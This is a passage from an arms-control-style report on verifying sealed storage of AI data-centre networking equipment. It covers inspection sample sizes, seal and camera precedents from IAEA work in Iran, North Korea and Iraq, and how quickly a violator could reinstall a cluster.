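Inspectors can't open all 500 crates on every visit, so they check a sample. The sample size depends mainly on how large a loss the other parties could tolerate. To have a 95% chance of catching someone who has replaced 5,000 of 100,000 transceivers with dummies, inspectors need to check about 60. To have the same chance of catching someone who has replaced only 50, they need to check about 5,800.

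### How much equipment a cheat would need

Al-Fares, Loukissas and Vahdat (2008), in *A Scalable, Commodity Data Center Network Architecture*, describe a layout called a fat tree, with identical switches in three layers. If each switch has k ports, the network has k blocks. Each block contains k/2 edge switches, which connect to the servers, and k/2 middle switches. Another (k/2)² core switches join the blocks together. Every edge switch uses half its ports for servers and half for the layer above, which gives:

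Endpoints = k × k/2 × k/2 = k³/4

Switches = k × k + (k/2)² = 5k²/4

An endpoint is one connection from a server to the network. In the newest clusters, each accelerator has its own. With 64-port switches, the network can connect 65,536 endpoints and needs 5,120 switches, the same count that *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives. The network has 65,536 links to servers and 131,072 between switches, or three per endpoint. If every link is optical, the network needs six transceivers per endpoint, or 393,216 in total, enough to fill about four of the example warehouses. Using copper for the server links would cut the total to 262,144.

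Some of the largest real clusters need less equipment per accelerator. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for the training clusters of OpenAI and Microsoft. It splits each accelerator's 800 Gb/s connection into eight 100 Gb/s connections, each on its own parallel network. A switch with 64 ports at 800 Gb/s can then work as one with 512 ports at 100 Gb/s, so two layers of switches are enough to join 131,072 accelerators. This design takes 6,144 switches. Per accelerator, that is three-fifths of the switches in the three-layer design, and it needs two-thirds of the optics. The paper also shows data from a training job on 75,000 accelerators. A cluster of that size would need about 300,000 transceivers, assuming four 800 Gb/s transceivers per accelerator.

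A cheat could also use fewer switches by accepting a slower network. Al-Fares and colleagues reported in 2008 that servers in typical data centres could send 2.5 to 8 times as much data as the network could carry between them. AI clusters sometimes make the same compromise. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a DeepSeek cluster of 10,000 accelerators split into two zones, with a limited number of links between them. The cluster used 122 switches, while a full three-layer network would have needed 200.

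A cheat's networking needs fall most when a removal scheme leaves some equipment in place. If pods of 128 accelerators keep their fast internal links, a cheat only has to connect the pods to each other. Scher and Thiergart estimated that ordinary training needs 131 GB/s in and out of each pod. An 800 Gb/s link carries 100 GB/s each way, so two links per pod would be enough. A cluster of 65,536 accelerators has 512 pods, which would need 1,024 links to a small two-layer network and another 1,024 inside it.

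| Network for 65,536 accelerators | Switches | Transceivers, all links optical |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers, full speed | 5,120 | 393,216 |
| Two layers, eight parallel networks | 3,072 | 262,144 |
| Three layers, one-eighth of the capacity above the edge | about 1,550 | about 164,000 |
| Links between existing pods only | 48 | 4,096 |

Common methods of averaging gradients send about twice as much data as Scher and Thiergart's figure, which would require three links per pod and 6,144 transceivers. A reasonable quantity of concern for this cluster is therefore about 5,000 transceivers. The full network contains almost 80 times as many, so an inspectorate that based its plans on the full network would be looking for far too large a theft.

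Even 5,000 may be too high. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites INTELLECT-1, a distributed training run whose sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. If the 13.1 MB/s in Scher and Thiergart's table were enough to train a frontier model, a cheat could use ordinary office networking and would have little need for the stored equipment.

The number also depends on what the agreement bans. About 320 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in 90 days, assuming each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. That is fewer than three pods, and a single pod could reach the limit in seven and a half months with no extra links. Storing networking equipment can therefore help prevent very large training runs, but it can't enforce a limit that low.

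Counting devices also becomes misleading as devices get faster. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (2026) bases its cost estimates on a switch with 64 ports of 1.6 terabits per second each, twice the speed assumed above. A thief would need only half as many transceivers of that speed. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* models a similar strategy for nuclear material, in which the thief empties as few items as possible. The parties could define the quantity of concern as total capacity and have inspectors sample each speed of transceiver separately.

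### From a quantity to a sample size

Suppose a warehouse holds N transceivers, r of them are dummies, and inspectors check n at random. Any one dummy escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so all r of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^r. If the parties accept a chance β of missing them all, then:

(1 − n/N)^r = β

n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann use the same formula for nuclear material in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*. The formula is slightly approximate because it treats each dummy's chance of going undetected as independent of the others. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr found that the IAEA's own approximate formula overstates the number of checks needed by at most three in the cases that matter for safeguards.

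For a stock of 100,000, and a test that always recognises a dummy, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Chance of finding at least one dummy | 5,000 dummies | 500 dummies | 50 dummies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 45 | 446 |
| 50% | 14 | 139 | 1,377 |
| 90% | 47 | 460 | 4,501 |
| 95% | 60 | 598 | 5,816 |

The first three rows are the IAEA's low, medium and high levels. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) reports that the agency has set higher levels for material that a state could readily use in a weapon. A stored transceiver is ready to plug in, so by the same reasoning it belongs near the bottom of the table.

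When only a small fraction of the stock is missing, the numbers in the 95% row are close to three divided by that fraction. For example, if 0.5% is missing, inspectors must check about 3 / 0.005 = 600 devices.

The formula also shows that inspectors must check about 0.06% of the stock, whatever its size, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 5,000 dummies. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) calculates that a full fat tree for a very large data centre would need 2.4 million links between switches. If those links are optical, they use 4.8 million transceivers, and inspectors would need to check about 2,900 of them to have the same chance of detecting the theft of 5,000.

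### Tests that miss some dummies

The table assumes that inspectors recognise every dummy they pick up. If a check recognises a dummy only with probability q, the chance that a single random check exposes one is q × r/N. The chance of missing everything is then about:

(1 − q·r/N)^n

If 500 of 100,000 transceivers are dummies, 600 perfect checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If each check has only a 50% chance of recognizing a dummy (q = 0.5), the chance falls to 78%, and inspectors need about twice as many checks, 1,200, to get back to 95%.

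This works only if the test's mistakes are independent. Suppose instead there is a 50% chance that the thief has found a way to make every dummy pass. The test still has a 50% chance of detecting any given dummy, but inspectors now have only a 50% chance of catching the thief, even if they check all 100,000 transceivers. A state that can rehearse against copies of the inspectors' equipment is more likely to produce this second kind of failure.

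One remedy is to combine many quick checks with a few thorough ones. Suppose the quick check is a one-minute photograph of the tag. The thorough check takes ten minutes and adds an X-ray, a full-speed link test and a look at the tag under a microscope. If the thorough check always works, three possible plans compare as follows for 500 dummies:

| Plan | Inspection time | Detection if photographs expose half the dummies | Detection if photographs expose none |
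|---|---|---|---|
| 600 thorough checks | 100 hours | 95% | 95% |
| 1,200 quick checks | 20 hours | 95% | 0% |
| 1,000 quick and 100 thorough checks | 33 hours | 95% | 39% |

The mixed plan takes a third as long as the thorough one and still has some chance of exposing an excellent forgery. If the dummies stay in place, four visits would raise the chance of detection from 39% to about 87%.

A few precise measurements help inspectors of nuclear material more than they help inspectors of transceivers. A thief who takes only a little nuclear material from each container, so that quick measurements miss the loss, has to tamper with many more containers, and a small number of precise measurements is then likely to include one of them. Lu and colleagues use this trade-off to divide a sample between instruments of different accuracy. A transceiver thief doesn't face it, because stealing 500 transceivers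 leaves 500 dummies, however good the dummies are. Better dummies cost more, but that may not deter a government.

### Keeping the sample unpredictable

The formula assumes that each transceiver is equally likely to be sampled. If the owner knows in advance which 60 the inspectors will choose, the owner can pass by putting genuine transceivers in only those places. Checking every tenth crate has the same weakness once the owner notices the pattern.

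Inspectors should therefore draw the sample after they arrive and all movement in the warehouse has stopped. Each side could supply a random number, and the two numbers could be combined to generate the list of devices to check. Neither side could then steer the choice, which would also protect the owner from inspectors who wanted to look at particular equipment.

The visits need to be unannounced as well, so that the owner can't borrow transceivers from another site beforehand. At the end of 2013, the IAEA had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities and short-notice schemes at 46. Some of these schemes depend on an electronic "mailbox", where the operator regularly submits records of what has arrived, moved or left, and can't alter or withdraw them later. Inspectors who arrive at short notice compare what is in the building with records the operator filed before knowing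 they were coming. A warehouse owner could file the position of every crate each evening in the same way.

### Sampling from sealed crates

Inspectors who pick 60 transceivers at random from 500 crates will usually have to open about 57 crates. Checking 60 transceivers from a single crate would mean breaking and replacing only one seal, but they would not be a random sample from all 500 crates.

That would work well against a thief who had swapped ten transceivers in every crate, but that thief would have had to defeat 500 seals. A thief who wants to defeat as few seals as possible will swap the entire contents of 25 crates, and a single opened crate has only a 5% chance of being one of them. Taking one transceiver from each of 60 crates gives about a 95% chance of detecting either swap. The IAEA calls choosing containers first and then items inside them a two-stage plan.

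Larger sealed units make sampling harder. If only the pallets have seals, a thief can get 5,000 transceivers from three of the 50 pallets. The formula then gives a sample of 32 pallets for a 95% chance of including one of the three (the exact answer is 31), and inspectors would have to check several transceivers on each. If only the five cages have seals, the thief needs to enter just one, and inspectors have to open all five. This is another reason to put a cheap seal on every crate.

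### Thefts spread over many warehouses

A state with a dozen such warehouses would have 1.2 million transceivers in storage. A thief could collect 5,000 by taking about 417 from each warehouse and leaving dummies in their place. If inspectors check 60 transceivers per warehouse, they have only a 22% chance of finding a dummy at any one site, but a 95% chance of finding at least one across all 720 checks. The chance is about the same if the thief takes all 5,000 from a single warehouse, so spreading out the theft doesn't make detection less likely as long as inspectors sample every site at the same rate.

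Spreading the losses across warehouses does help hide them if inspectors visit only some of the sites. If they visit three of the twelve, their chance of detection falls to 53%. Spreading also helps if inspectors judge each warehouse separately. A rule that treats any discrepancy below 1% of the stock as a bookkeeping error would dismiss all twelve losses, because each is only about 0.4%. The parties should therefore set the quantity of concern for the whole state and add up discrepancies across sites.

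Even one confirmed dummy should lead to more checks. If inspectors find one dummy in a sample of 60, the best estimate is that the warehouse holds about 1,700 dummies, but the true number could plausibly be from about 40 to 9,000. The IAEA has follow-up sampling plans for this situation. The parties could agree in advance on how many more crates inspectors may open, so that inspectors don't have to negotiate this with the owner during the visit.

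### The workload in inspector-days

We can estimate the working time for the dozen-warehouse plan by assuming that, on each quarterly visit, inspectors spend two minutes on each of the 500 crate seals, six minutes opening and resealing each crate they sample, and ten minutes on each thorough check. The quantity of concern applies to all twelve warehouses together, and the chance of detection is 95%.

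| Quantity of concern | Checks per visit | Person-days per visit | Person-days per warehouse each year | Person-days for 12 warehouses each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 60 | 4 | 16 | about 200 |
| 500 | 598 | 21 | 83 | about 1,000 |
| 50 | 5,816 | 130 | 518 | about 6,200 |

For a quantity of concern of 5,000, the work fits easily within the nuclear cap of 50 person-days a year, and half of it is checking seals. The 48 visits a year would be about 2% of the 1,983 inspections the IAEA carried out in 2009. At 500, inspectors would have to open every crate on every visit and would exceed the cap. At 50, each warehouse would need about ten times the cap. The mixed plan would reduce the workload at 500 and 50, but would give less protection against good forgeries.

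These totals understate the staff needed. The IAEA counts 300 person-days as a person-year but counts travel and rest separately, so the first plan would take more than the one inspector it appears to need. Inspectors would probably work in pairs, and unannounced visits would require some of them to live nearby or keep valid visas at all times.

Ansari rates physical inspection as the only one of six verification methods for AI hardware that governments could use now, but warns that inspections are hard to scale up because they take so much labour, and that they can't provide continuous monitoring. For stored transceivers, the labour looks manageable if the quantity of concern stays in the thousands. If better training methods cut that quantity to a few dozen, the same dozen warehouses would need about 30 times as much inspection.

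## How have seals and cameras on stored equipment fared in practice?

The closest parallel to a warehouse of switches is a hall at Natanz where Iran kept thousands of surplus centrifuges under IAEA monitoring from 2016. When Iran began using some of them again in 2019, inspectors knew at once. Iran ended the monitoring in 2021, and the IAEA can no longer say how many centrifuges the country has.

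### Iran's surplus centrifuges

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Operators connect a hundred or more of them with pipes to form a cascade. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Iran agreed under the 2015 nuclear deal to cut its IR-1 centrifuges, the oldest type, from nearly 20,000 to 6,100. The deal let Iran store the other 14,000 or so for 15 years under continuous monitoring instead of destroying them.

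The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed on 16 January 2016 that the excess machines from the main enrichment plant were in that plant's Hall B. The hall also held two whole cascades from the pilot plant on the same site, each with 164 machines of a newer type, the IR-2m or the IR-4. Iran had also stored pipework there, which is part of the equipment that joins centrifuges together.

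The monitoring in Iran was about as strong as an AI inspectorate could hope for. Iran allowed electronic seals that reported their status to inspectors on site, gave inspectors long-term visas, and let them into the Natanz buildings daily on request. Inspectors also counted and numbered Iran's stock of rotor tubes and bellows, the key parts for making new centrifuges.

The deal required Iran to disable a few items so that they could not simply be taken out of storage and used again. Iran filled the openings of a reactor vessel with concrete and injected epoxy resin into the pipework of one cascade.

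For more than three years the storage worked as planned. The IAEA reported in 2016 that Iran had taken no IR-1 centrifuges out of storage. In January 2017, the IAEA's Director General confirmed that Iran had moved the surplus from its other enrichment plant, at Fordow, to Natanz by the deadline (Amano, 2017, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran Concerning Centrifuge Removal*). Iran could withdraw IR-1s to replace failed machines, and in November 2020 the IAEA reported 20 such withdrawals in about two months. These withdrawals are the closest recorded parallel to the authorised openings that a warehouse of switches would need.

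### Back into use

The United States left the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began dropping its own commitments step by step. On 8 September 2019, Iran told the IAEA in writing that it would reinstall the piping for one cascade of 164 IR-4s and one of 164 IR-2ms. The IAEA (2019) reported that inspectors saw the preparations the same day. By 25 September, Iran was also reinstalling the centrifuges, according to a later IAEA update. These were almost certainly the stored machines, because the types and numbers match the two cascades in Hall B.

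The IR-2m cascade moved again a year later, into the main plant. The first three dates below come from the IAEA's November 2020 report, and the rest come from its updates (IAEA 2020; IAEA 2021).

| Date | What inspectors saw or Iran told them |
|---|---|
| 27 September 2020 | Iran has dismantled the IR-2m cascade at the pilot plant |
| 11 October 2020 | The cascade is in place at the main plant |
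| 9 November 2020 | Pipes connect it to the feed and withdrawal equipment, but it is not running |
| Later in November 2020 | The cascade is running, with 174 machines |
| 2 December 2020 | Iran writes that it intends to install three more IR-2m cascades |
| 30 January 2021 | A second IR-2m cascade is running |

Iran therefore needed at most about two weeks to move a cascade and bolt it down, and about two months from announcing a new one to running it. It was working openly and may not have been in a hurry. Installing the connections took longer than installing the machines, and the same might be true of an AI cluster.

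At this stage the monitoring worked as intended. In November 2020 the IAEA could still state that every centrifuge in storage was under continuous monitoring. The other parties knew what Iran was reinstalling, where and how fast, but had not agreed on a response that would stop it.

Iran also needed the old stock less and less. In August 2024 the main plant had 31 IR-2m cascades, according to the IAEA's 2024 report in the same series. At 174 machines each, that is about 5,400, several times the thousand or so that Iran had put into storage, so most of them must have been new. Storing equipment delays its owner less once the owner can make replacements faster than it could unpack the originals.

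### The cameras come down

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal altogether. According to the IAEA, the activities Iran no longer allowed included continuous monitoring to verify that the stored centrifuges were still in storage. This was more than a year before the better-known removal of the cameras.

Two days earlier, Iran and the IAEA had reached a temporary technical understanding. The agency's extra cameras and meters would keep running, but the recordings would stay in Iran under seal, and inspectors would see them only if Iran returned to the deal. Such recordings might help inspectors reconstruct events later, but can't alert them while the events are happening.

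This arrangement lapsed on 24 June 2021, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) quotes the agency's director general complaining that inspectors could not service the equipment or replace its storage media. Also that month, an incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj damaged some of the IAEA's equipment and destroyed data. Iran let inspectors install new cameras there in December. In its June 2022 report, the IAEA said it could not rule out that the workshop had made parts between the incident and the installation of the new cameras.

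Inspectors could draw a clearer conclusion from the seals than from the cameras. When Iran moved the Karaj machines to Natanz in 2022, inspectors found them still under seal and concluded that they were not running, according to the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation. At another new workshop, in Isfahan, the IAEA could not tell whether production had begun, because Iran was holding the camera recordings. The conclusion about the Karaj machines held only while the seals stayed on, and on 13 April 2022 Iran informed the IAEA (2022) that the machines would start work that day.

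On 8 June 2022, Iran wrote that it was removing the monitoring equipment it had accepted only because of the nuclear deal, including 27 cameras. The next day, IAEA inspectors took down cameras in Tehran and Isfahan and sealed them in storage with their recordings. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reported that about 40 other cameras would stay because Iran's basic safeguards agreement required them. That agreement covers nuclear material, so the removals mostly affected the monitoring of equipment. If a new treaty on AI hardware collapsed, its cameras could be removed too, because no older treaty would require them.

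The IAEA estimated that it could still check Iran's declarations against the recordings if the cameras were back in place within three to four weeks. Iran let it reinstall some of them, but long after those weeks had passed. By 2024 the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, and in September 2025 it reported that it would not be able to restore that continuity.

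Counting again would not have solved the problem, because without a record of production inspectors could not check whether Iran had shown them every centrifuge. Sealed transceivers could be checked if inspectors had recorded each device's identifier at intake. After a two-year gap, they could return and confirm whether the same 100,000 were there. But they could not easily tell whether the owner had removed 5,000 of them, used them to train a model and put them back. Signs of ageing in the lasers might reveal heavy use, but only after the model had been trained.

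### After the wars of 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks started, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Because inspectors had been at Fordow on 10 June and at the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June, the IAEA knows fairly well what Iran had the day before the war. Iran had installed 125 full-sized cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges. It also had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, or roughly ten significant quantities, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it.

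They know much less about the present. A second round of attacks began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), states that inspectors had since visited only the Bushehr power plant. The agency could not provide information on the size or whereabouts of the enriched uranium, or on the current number of centrifuges. Satellite images had shown vehicles at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but such images do not show what the vehicles are carrying.

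Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but bombing began the next day, when inspectors had planned to visit, and they never verified the plant. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location in November 2026. An AI inspectorate would face a similar risk during intake. Testing and tagging the stock of a single warehouse might take more than five weeks, and a crisis in the third week would leave nearly half of it unverified.

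Iran and the Western powers disagree about who caused the blackout. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on 19 November that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" over the bombed sites. Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran confuses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. The dates partly support both accounts. Iran chose to end the monitoring of its stored centrifuges four years before the bombing. The attacks first forced inspectors away from the enriched uranium, and Iran has kept them away since.

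### North Korea cuts the seals

In 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. The IAEA put seals and cameras at the main site, Yongbyon, which had a small reactor, a plant for separating plutonium, and a pond holding about 8,000 used fuel rods.

On 12 December 2002, North Korea told the IAEA that it was ending the freeze and asked it to remove its seals and cameras. Later that month, North Korean staff cut the seals and disabled the cameras. The last inspectors left on 31 December, and on 10 January 2003 the government announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had obliged it to accept inspections.

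The rods probably contained 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, or more than three significant quantities. North Korea later said it had finished separating the plutonium by the end of June 2003. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, saw the empty pond on a visit in January 2004.

So the outside world had about six months' warning, if North Korea's date is right. The IAEA's board reported the matter to the UN Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. Better seals would not have changed any of this. Inspectors returned in 2007, and in April 2009 North Korea ordered them to remove their seals and cameras and leave again.

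### Iraq loses tagged machines and sealed explosives

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq could keep "dual-use" equipment, such as precision machine tools, which can make car parts or centrifuge parts. UN and IAEA inspectors tagged many of these machines, required Iraq to report any move, and watched some workshops with cameras. Networking equipment is also dual-use, since a switch can carry traffic for ordinary customers or for a forbidden training run.

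Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and came back in November 2002. The best-documented change while they were away involved HMX, a powerful explosive that can be used in nuclear weapons. The IAEA had sealed Iraq's stock in bunkers at a site called Al Qaqaa. When inspectors returned, 196 of the 228 tonnes were there. Iraq declared that it had mixed the other 32 tonnes into industrial explosives. This may well have been true, but the IAEA told the Security Council in early 2003 that it had no technical way to confirm how much Iraq had used this way.

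The inspectors left again in March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion of Iraq. In October 2004, Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, wrote to the Security Council that satellite pictures showed widespread and apparently systematic dismantling of sites the agency had monitored. Whole buildings that had housed precision machines were gone. No state had reported any of the removals, although the rules required it. UN inspectors traced some missile engines and other equipment to scrapyards in the Netherlands and Jordan. A tag or serial number could show that scrap came from a monitored site, but it could not alert inspectors when the equipment was removed.

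That same month, Iraq's new government told the IAEA that the remaining HMX had disappeared too, along with other explosives. Whoever took the explosives may not have had to break the seals. ABC News reported at the time that inspectors had noted in early 2003 that some bunkers had ventilation slats in their sides, which a thief could remove without touching the seal on the door. A slatted crate of transceivers would have the same weakness.

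The IAEA was more successful in accounting for uranium at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site, where looters broke into a sealed store in 2003. Inspectors returned in June, weighed what was left, and recovered most of the rest. They estimated that at least 10 kilograms of uranium compounds might have gone missing from a stock of hundreds of tonnes. The estimate was possible because they had good pre-war records and soon regained access. The tagged machines also had records, but nobody returned soon enough to check the machines against them.

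### Nepal's weapons containers

Nepal's civil war ended in 2006 with an agreement between the government and Maoist rebels. The rebels gathered in camps, where the UN registered 3,475 of their weapons in early 2007. All but those needed to guard the camps went into steel containers. The national army locked up an equal number of its own weapons.

The rebels kept the keys to the containers and could open them at any time, but doing so would set off a siren, and UN monitors watched the storage areas around the clock. The monitors also had a list of the weapons and could inspect them. This arrangement worked much like a tamper-indicating seal, except that an opening would be discovered within seconds.

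The arrangement held, and UN monitors reported no mass removal of weapons before their mission ended in January 2011. A committee of Nepal's political parties then took over supervision, and the army took control of the rebels' containers in April 2012.

Neither side seems to have wanted another war, so the sirens probably deserve only part of the credit. There were also far fewer registered weapons than fighters, so critics suspected that the rebels had kept others elsewhere. Still, holding the keys probably made it easier for the rebels to lock up their guns before they knew whether the peace would last. For similar reasons, an AI company or a government might agree to store equipment that it would refuse to destroy.

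### How soon anyone knew

The time before inspectors found out depended mostly on whether the owner was hiding anything and whether inspectors could still get into the building:

| Episode | Type of loss | Time before inspectors knew |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea cuts the seals, 2002 | Open breakout | None: a letter came first |
| Iran reinstalls stored centrifuges, 2019 | Open return to use | None: the letter and the first work came on the same day |
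| HMX leaves Al Qaqaa, 1998–2002 | Loss of access, then a declared removal | Up to about four years |
| HMX vanishes from Al Qaqaa, 2003 | Loss of access, then an undeclared removal | Up to about 19 months |
| Karaj workshop, 2021 | Possible quiet production while cameras were out | Still not known |

In the open cases, monitoring removed any doubt about what was happening. That had some value, because the other parties did not have to argue over whether North Korea had restarted its programme. The outcome then depended on what they were willing to do. An open breakout with AI hardware could take much less time than North Korea's six months, because switches, unlike spent nuclear fuel, need no chemical processing before use.

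Loss of access damaged the record more than any tampering with seals did. Inspectors lost access in Iraq because of war, and in Iran because of a political decision and later war. A thief with a perfect counterfeit seal might empty a dozen crates, but the departure of inspectors puts the contents of every crate in the country in doubt. The parties to an agreement on AI hardware should probably put as much effort into planning for what happens after a six-month interruption as into the quality of the seals. They could, for example, store copies of the inventory abroad, agree on the order in which inspectors would check the sites on their return, and treat a long refusal of access as a breach in itself.

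The cases contain very little about covert theft under working seals and cameras, which is what seals and cameras are meant to guard against. None is a confirmed case of an owner swapping equipment for convincing substitutes. Monitoring may have deterred such swaps, or they may have gone undetected because, as Johnston points out, a defeated seal looks like an intact one.

We can't distinguish between these explanations using the historical record. The alleged use of dummy servers against export inspectors suggests that people will try this kind of deception with AI hardware, but we know about it only because the scheme failed.

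Counting failures among famous cases would bias the record in the other direction, making monitored storage look worse than it is. Journalists and diplomats write about Yongbyon and Natanz, but hardly anyone writes about a sealed store in a country that has complied with its commitments for thirty years.

### What arms-control specialists tell the AI field

In the newsletter piece *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), the nuclear-policy analyst Ankit Panda and his co-author James McKeon distinguish two forms of verification that AI researchers often conflate. The IAEA checks that activities inside a state are civilian, while arms-control verification lets the parties to an agreement check on one another. Panda and McKeon also argue that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same for AI.

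Sealed storage of networking equipment would use the IAEA's tools, but probably for an agreement between rivals. Iran and North Korea were inspected but did not inspect American sites in return. If the United States and China both stored equipment and one took its equipment back into use, the other could do the same. Nepal is a better guide to this situation than Iran, because both armies there had locked up weapons and each had something to lose if the other opened its containers. The threat to do the same is only useful if the second side can rebuild its clusters about as fast as the first.

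Panda and McKeon warn against planning everything around the worst case. Some of the AI proposals discussed earlier come close to this by assuming a government that has unlimited money and can make perfect forgeries. That assumption is useful for testing a seal, but requiring a scheme to defeat such a government before signing an agreement could rule out every scheme anyone can build.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example of such a dispute from 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both figures reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, rather than a technical calculation. Other disagreements also remained, and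 the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

Governments negotiating a warehouse agreement would have their own dispute like the one over three or seven inspections. The sampling formula gives the number of items inspectors must check to reach each level of assurance, but governments would still have to decide which level they need.

Daley's central claim is that solving one problem in AI verification can make another worse. More assurance usually means exposing more information, and efforts to protect that information leave more doubt, which domestic opponents can use to demand still more assurance. Daley is discussing an agreement to declare large training runs, where usage records might reveal how a company trains its models. Sealed crates expose much less, so the claim probably applies less strongly to storage.

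The addresses of the storage sites are still sensitive. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the access needed for verification can reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later war. A country that gathers most of its networking equipment into a dozen declared buildings gives its rivals a short list of targets. Declared Iranian sites were attacked in two successive years. A government that watched this happen may want more and smaller warehouses, which would cost more to inspect, even though the attacks don't prove that inspections helped anyone with targeting.

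*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper, draws on past cooperation to ask what the two countries could verify together. It divides verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and notes that they vary in maturity. Its most relevant suggestion for storage is research and development that both sides trust.

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods, before either country had ratified their treaty limiting the size of underground tests. Panda and McKeon similarly urge AI researchers to do the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely. In a small trial of sealed storage, each country could fill 20 crates with retired switches and transceivers, let the other seal and film them, and then spend six months trying to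 get something out unnoticed. Both would have to reveal their successful attacks at the end, and might hold back the best ones. The trial would still produce some evidence on secret swaps, which none of the historical cases can supply.

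## Would an alarm come in time to matter?

Suppose a violator removes 25 crates of transceivers from a warehouse. It then has to move the equipment, install it, test it and train a model before the other parties notice the loss, confirm it, decide what to do and act. If inspectors come only every three months, the violator could probably finish a training run before they return. With live alarms, the slowest step in the response is likely to be the other governments' decision.

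### How fast a violator could reinstall the equipment

We found no published time for refitting a stripped AI cluster, so any estimate has to start from build times for new clusters. In 2024 NVIDIA announced that it and xAI had built Colossus, which then had about 100,000 accelerators, in 122 days. Training started 19 days after the first rack arrived. The 19-day figure is the better guide because a violator already has the building and the accelerators, but the announcement doesn't give the share of the cluster that was running by then.

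Other figures are better treated as upper limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives around four months for the fastest completed frontier facility and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres by satellite, assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which covers interior work, racks and networking. Installation is also getting faster. In its results call for the 2026 fiscal year, Microsoft reported that its largest regions had cut the time between receiving new accelerators and putting them into live use by nearly 50% in a year.

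We can also estimate the labour directly. Suppose it takes two minutes to unpack a transceiver, clean the connector and plug it in, and two people need an hour per switch. NVIDIA's *System Disassembly, Disposal, and RMA Instructions* call for two people or lifting gear for its 33-kilogram liquid-cooled switches. For the cluster of 65,536 accelerators in the earlier examples, that gives:

| | Links between existing pods | Full three-layer network |
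|---|---|---|
| Transceivers | 5,000 | 393,216 |
| Switches | 48 | 5,120 |
| Installation work | 33 person-days | about 2,900 person-days |
| Time needed | under 2 days with 20 people | about 15 days with 200 people |

The equipment for the smaller job weighs about two tonnes, so one truck could carry it.

Testing will add to these times. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes the network as perhaps the hardest part of a new cluster to get running quickly. It needs hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables, and a noticeable share malfunction, for example because dust from the building site gets into the connectors. Operators disable the bad links so they don't slow down the rest.

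A violator doesn't have to wait until every link works, though. When Khashab and colleagues disabled 10% of the links between switches in a test network, bandwidth fell by only 11%. They work for NVIDIA and were testing its products, and they found that ordinary Ethernet performed less well. The result also depends on having many alternative paths. A pod with only two or three links to the outside has few alternatives, and losing all those links would cut it off.

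The time a violator would need also depends heavily on whether the old fibre is still in place. *RNG* (2026), which describes a network design in use at Amazon, explains that crews lay the main cables between rooms and install patch panels before the server racks arrive, because later cabling is slower and riskier. A scheme that stores the switches and transceivers but leaves the fibre in place spares the violator this slow work. Removing the fibre between pods as well would be a cheap way to delay a violator. Wiring mistakes would probably not add much delay. Amazon's crews connected fewer than 1.5% of cables wrongly, even though the design is deliberately irregular. At that rate, a network with 2,500 links would have fewer than 40 to fix.

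Ten days therefore seems a reasonable planning figure for reconnecting the pods, and a month for the full network. Both are guesses, and a crew that has rehearsed on spare equipment could be faster. Ten days is about the IAEA's conversion time for plutonium metal, which is among the shortest in its table.

### How long the violator has to train

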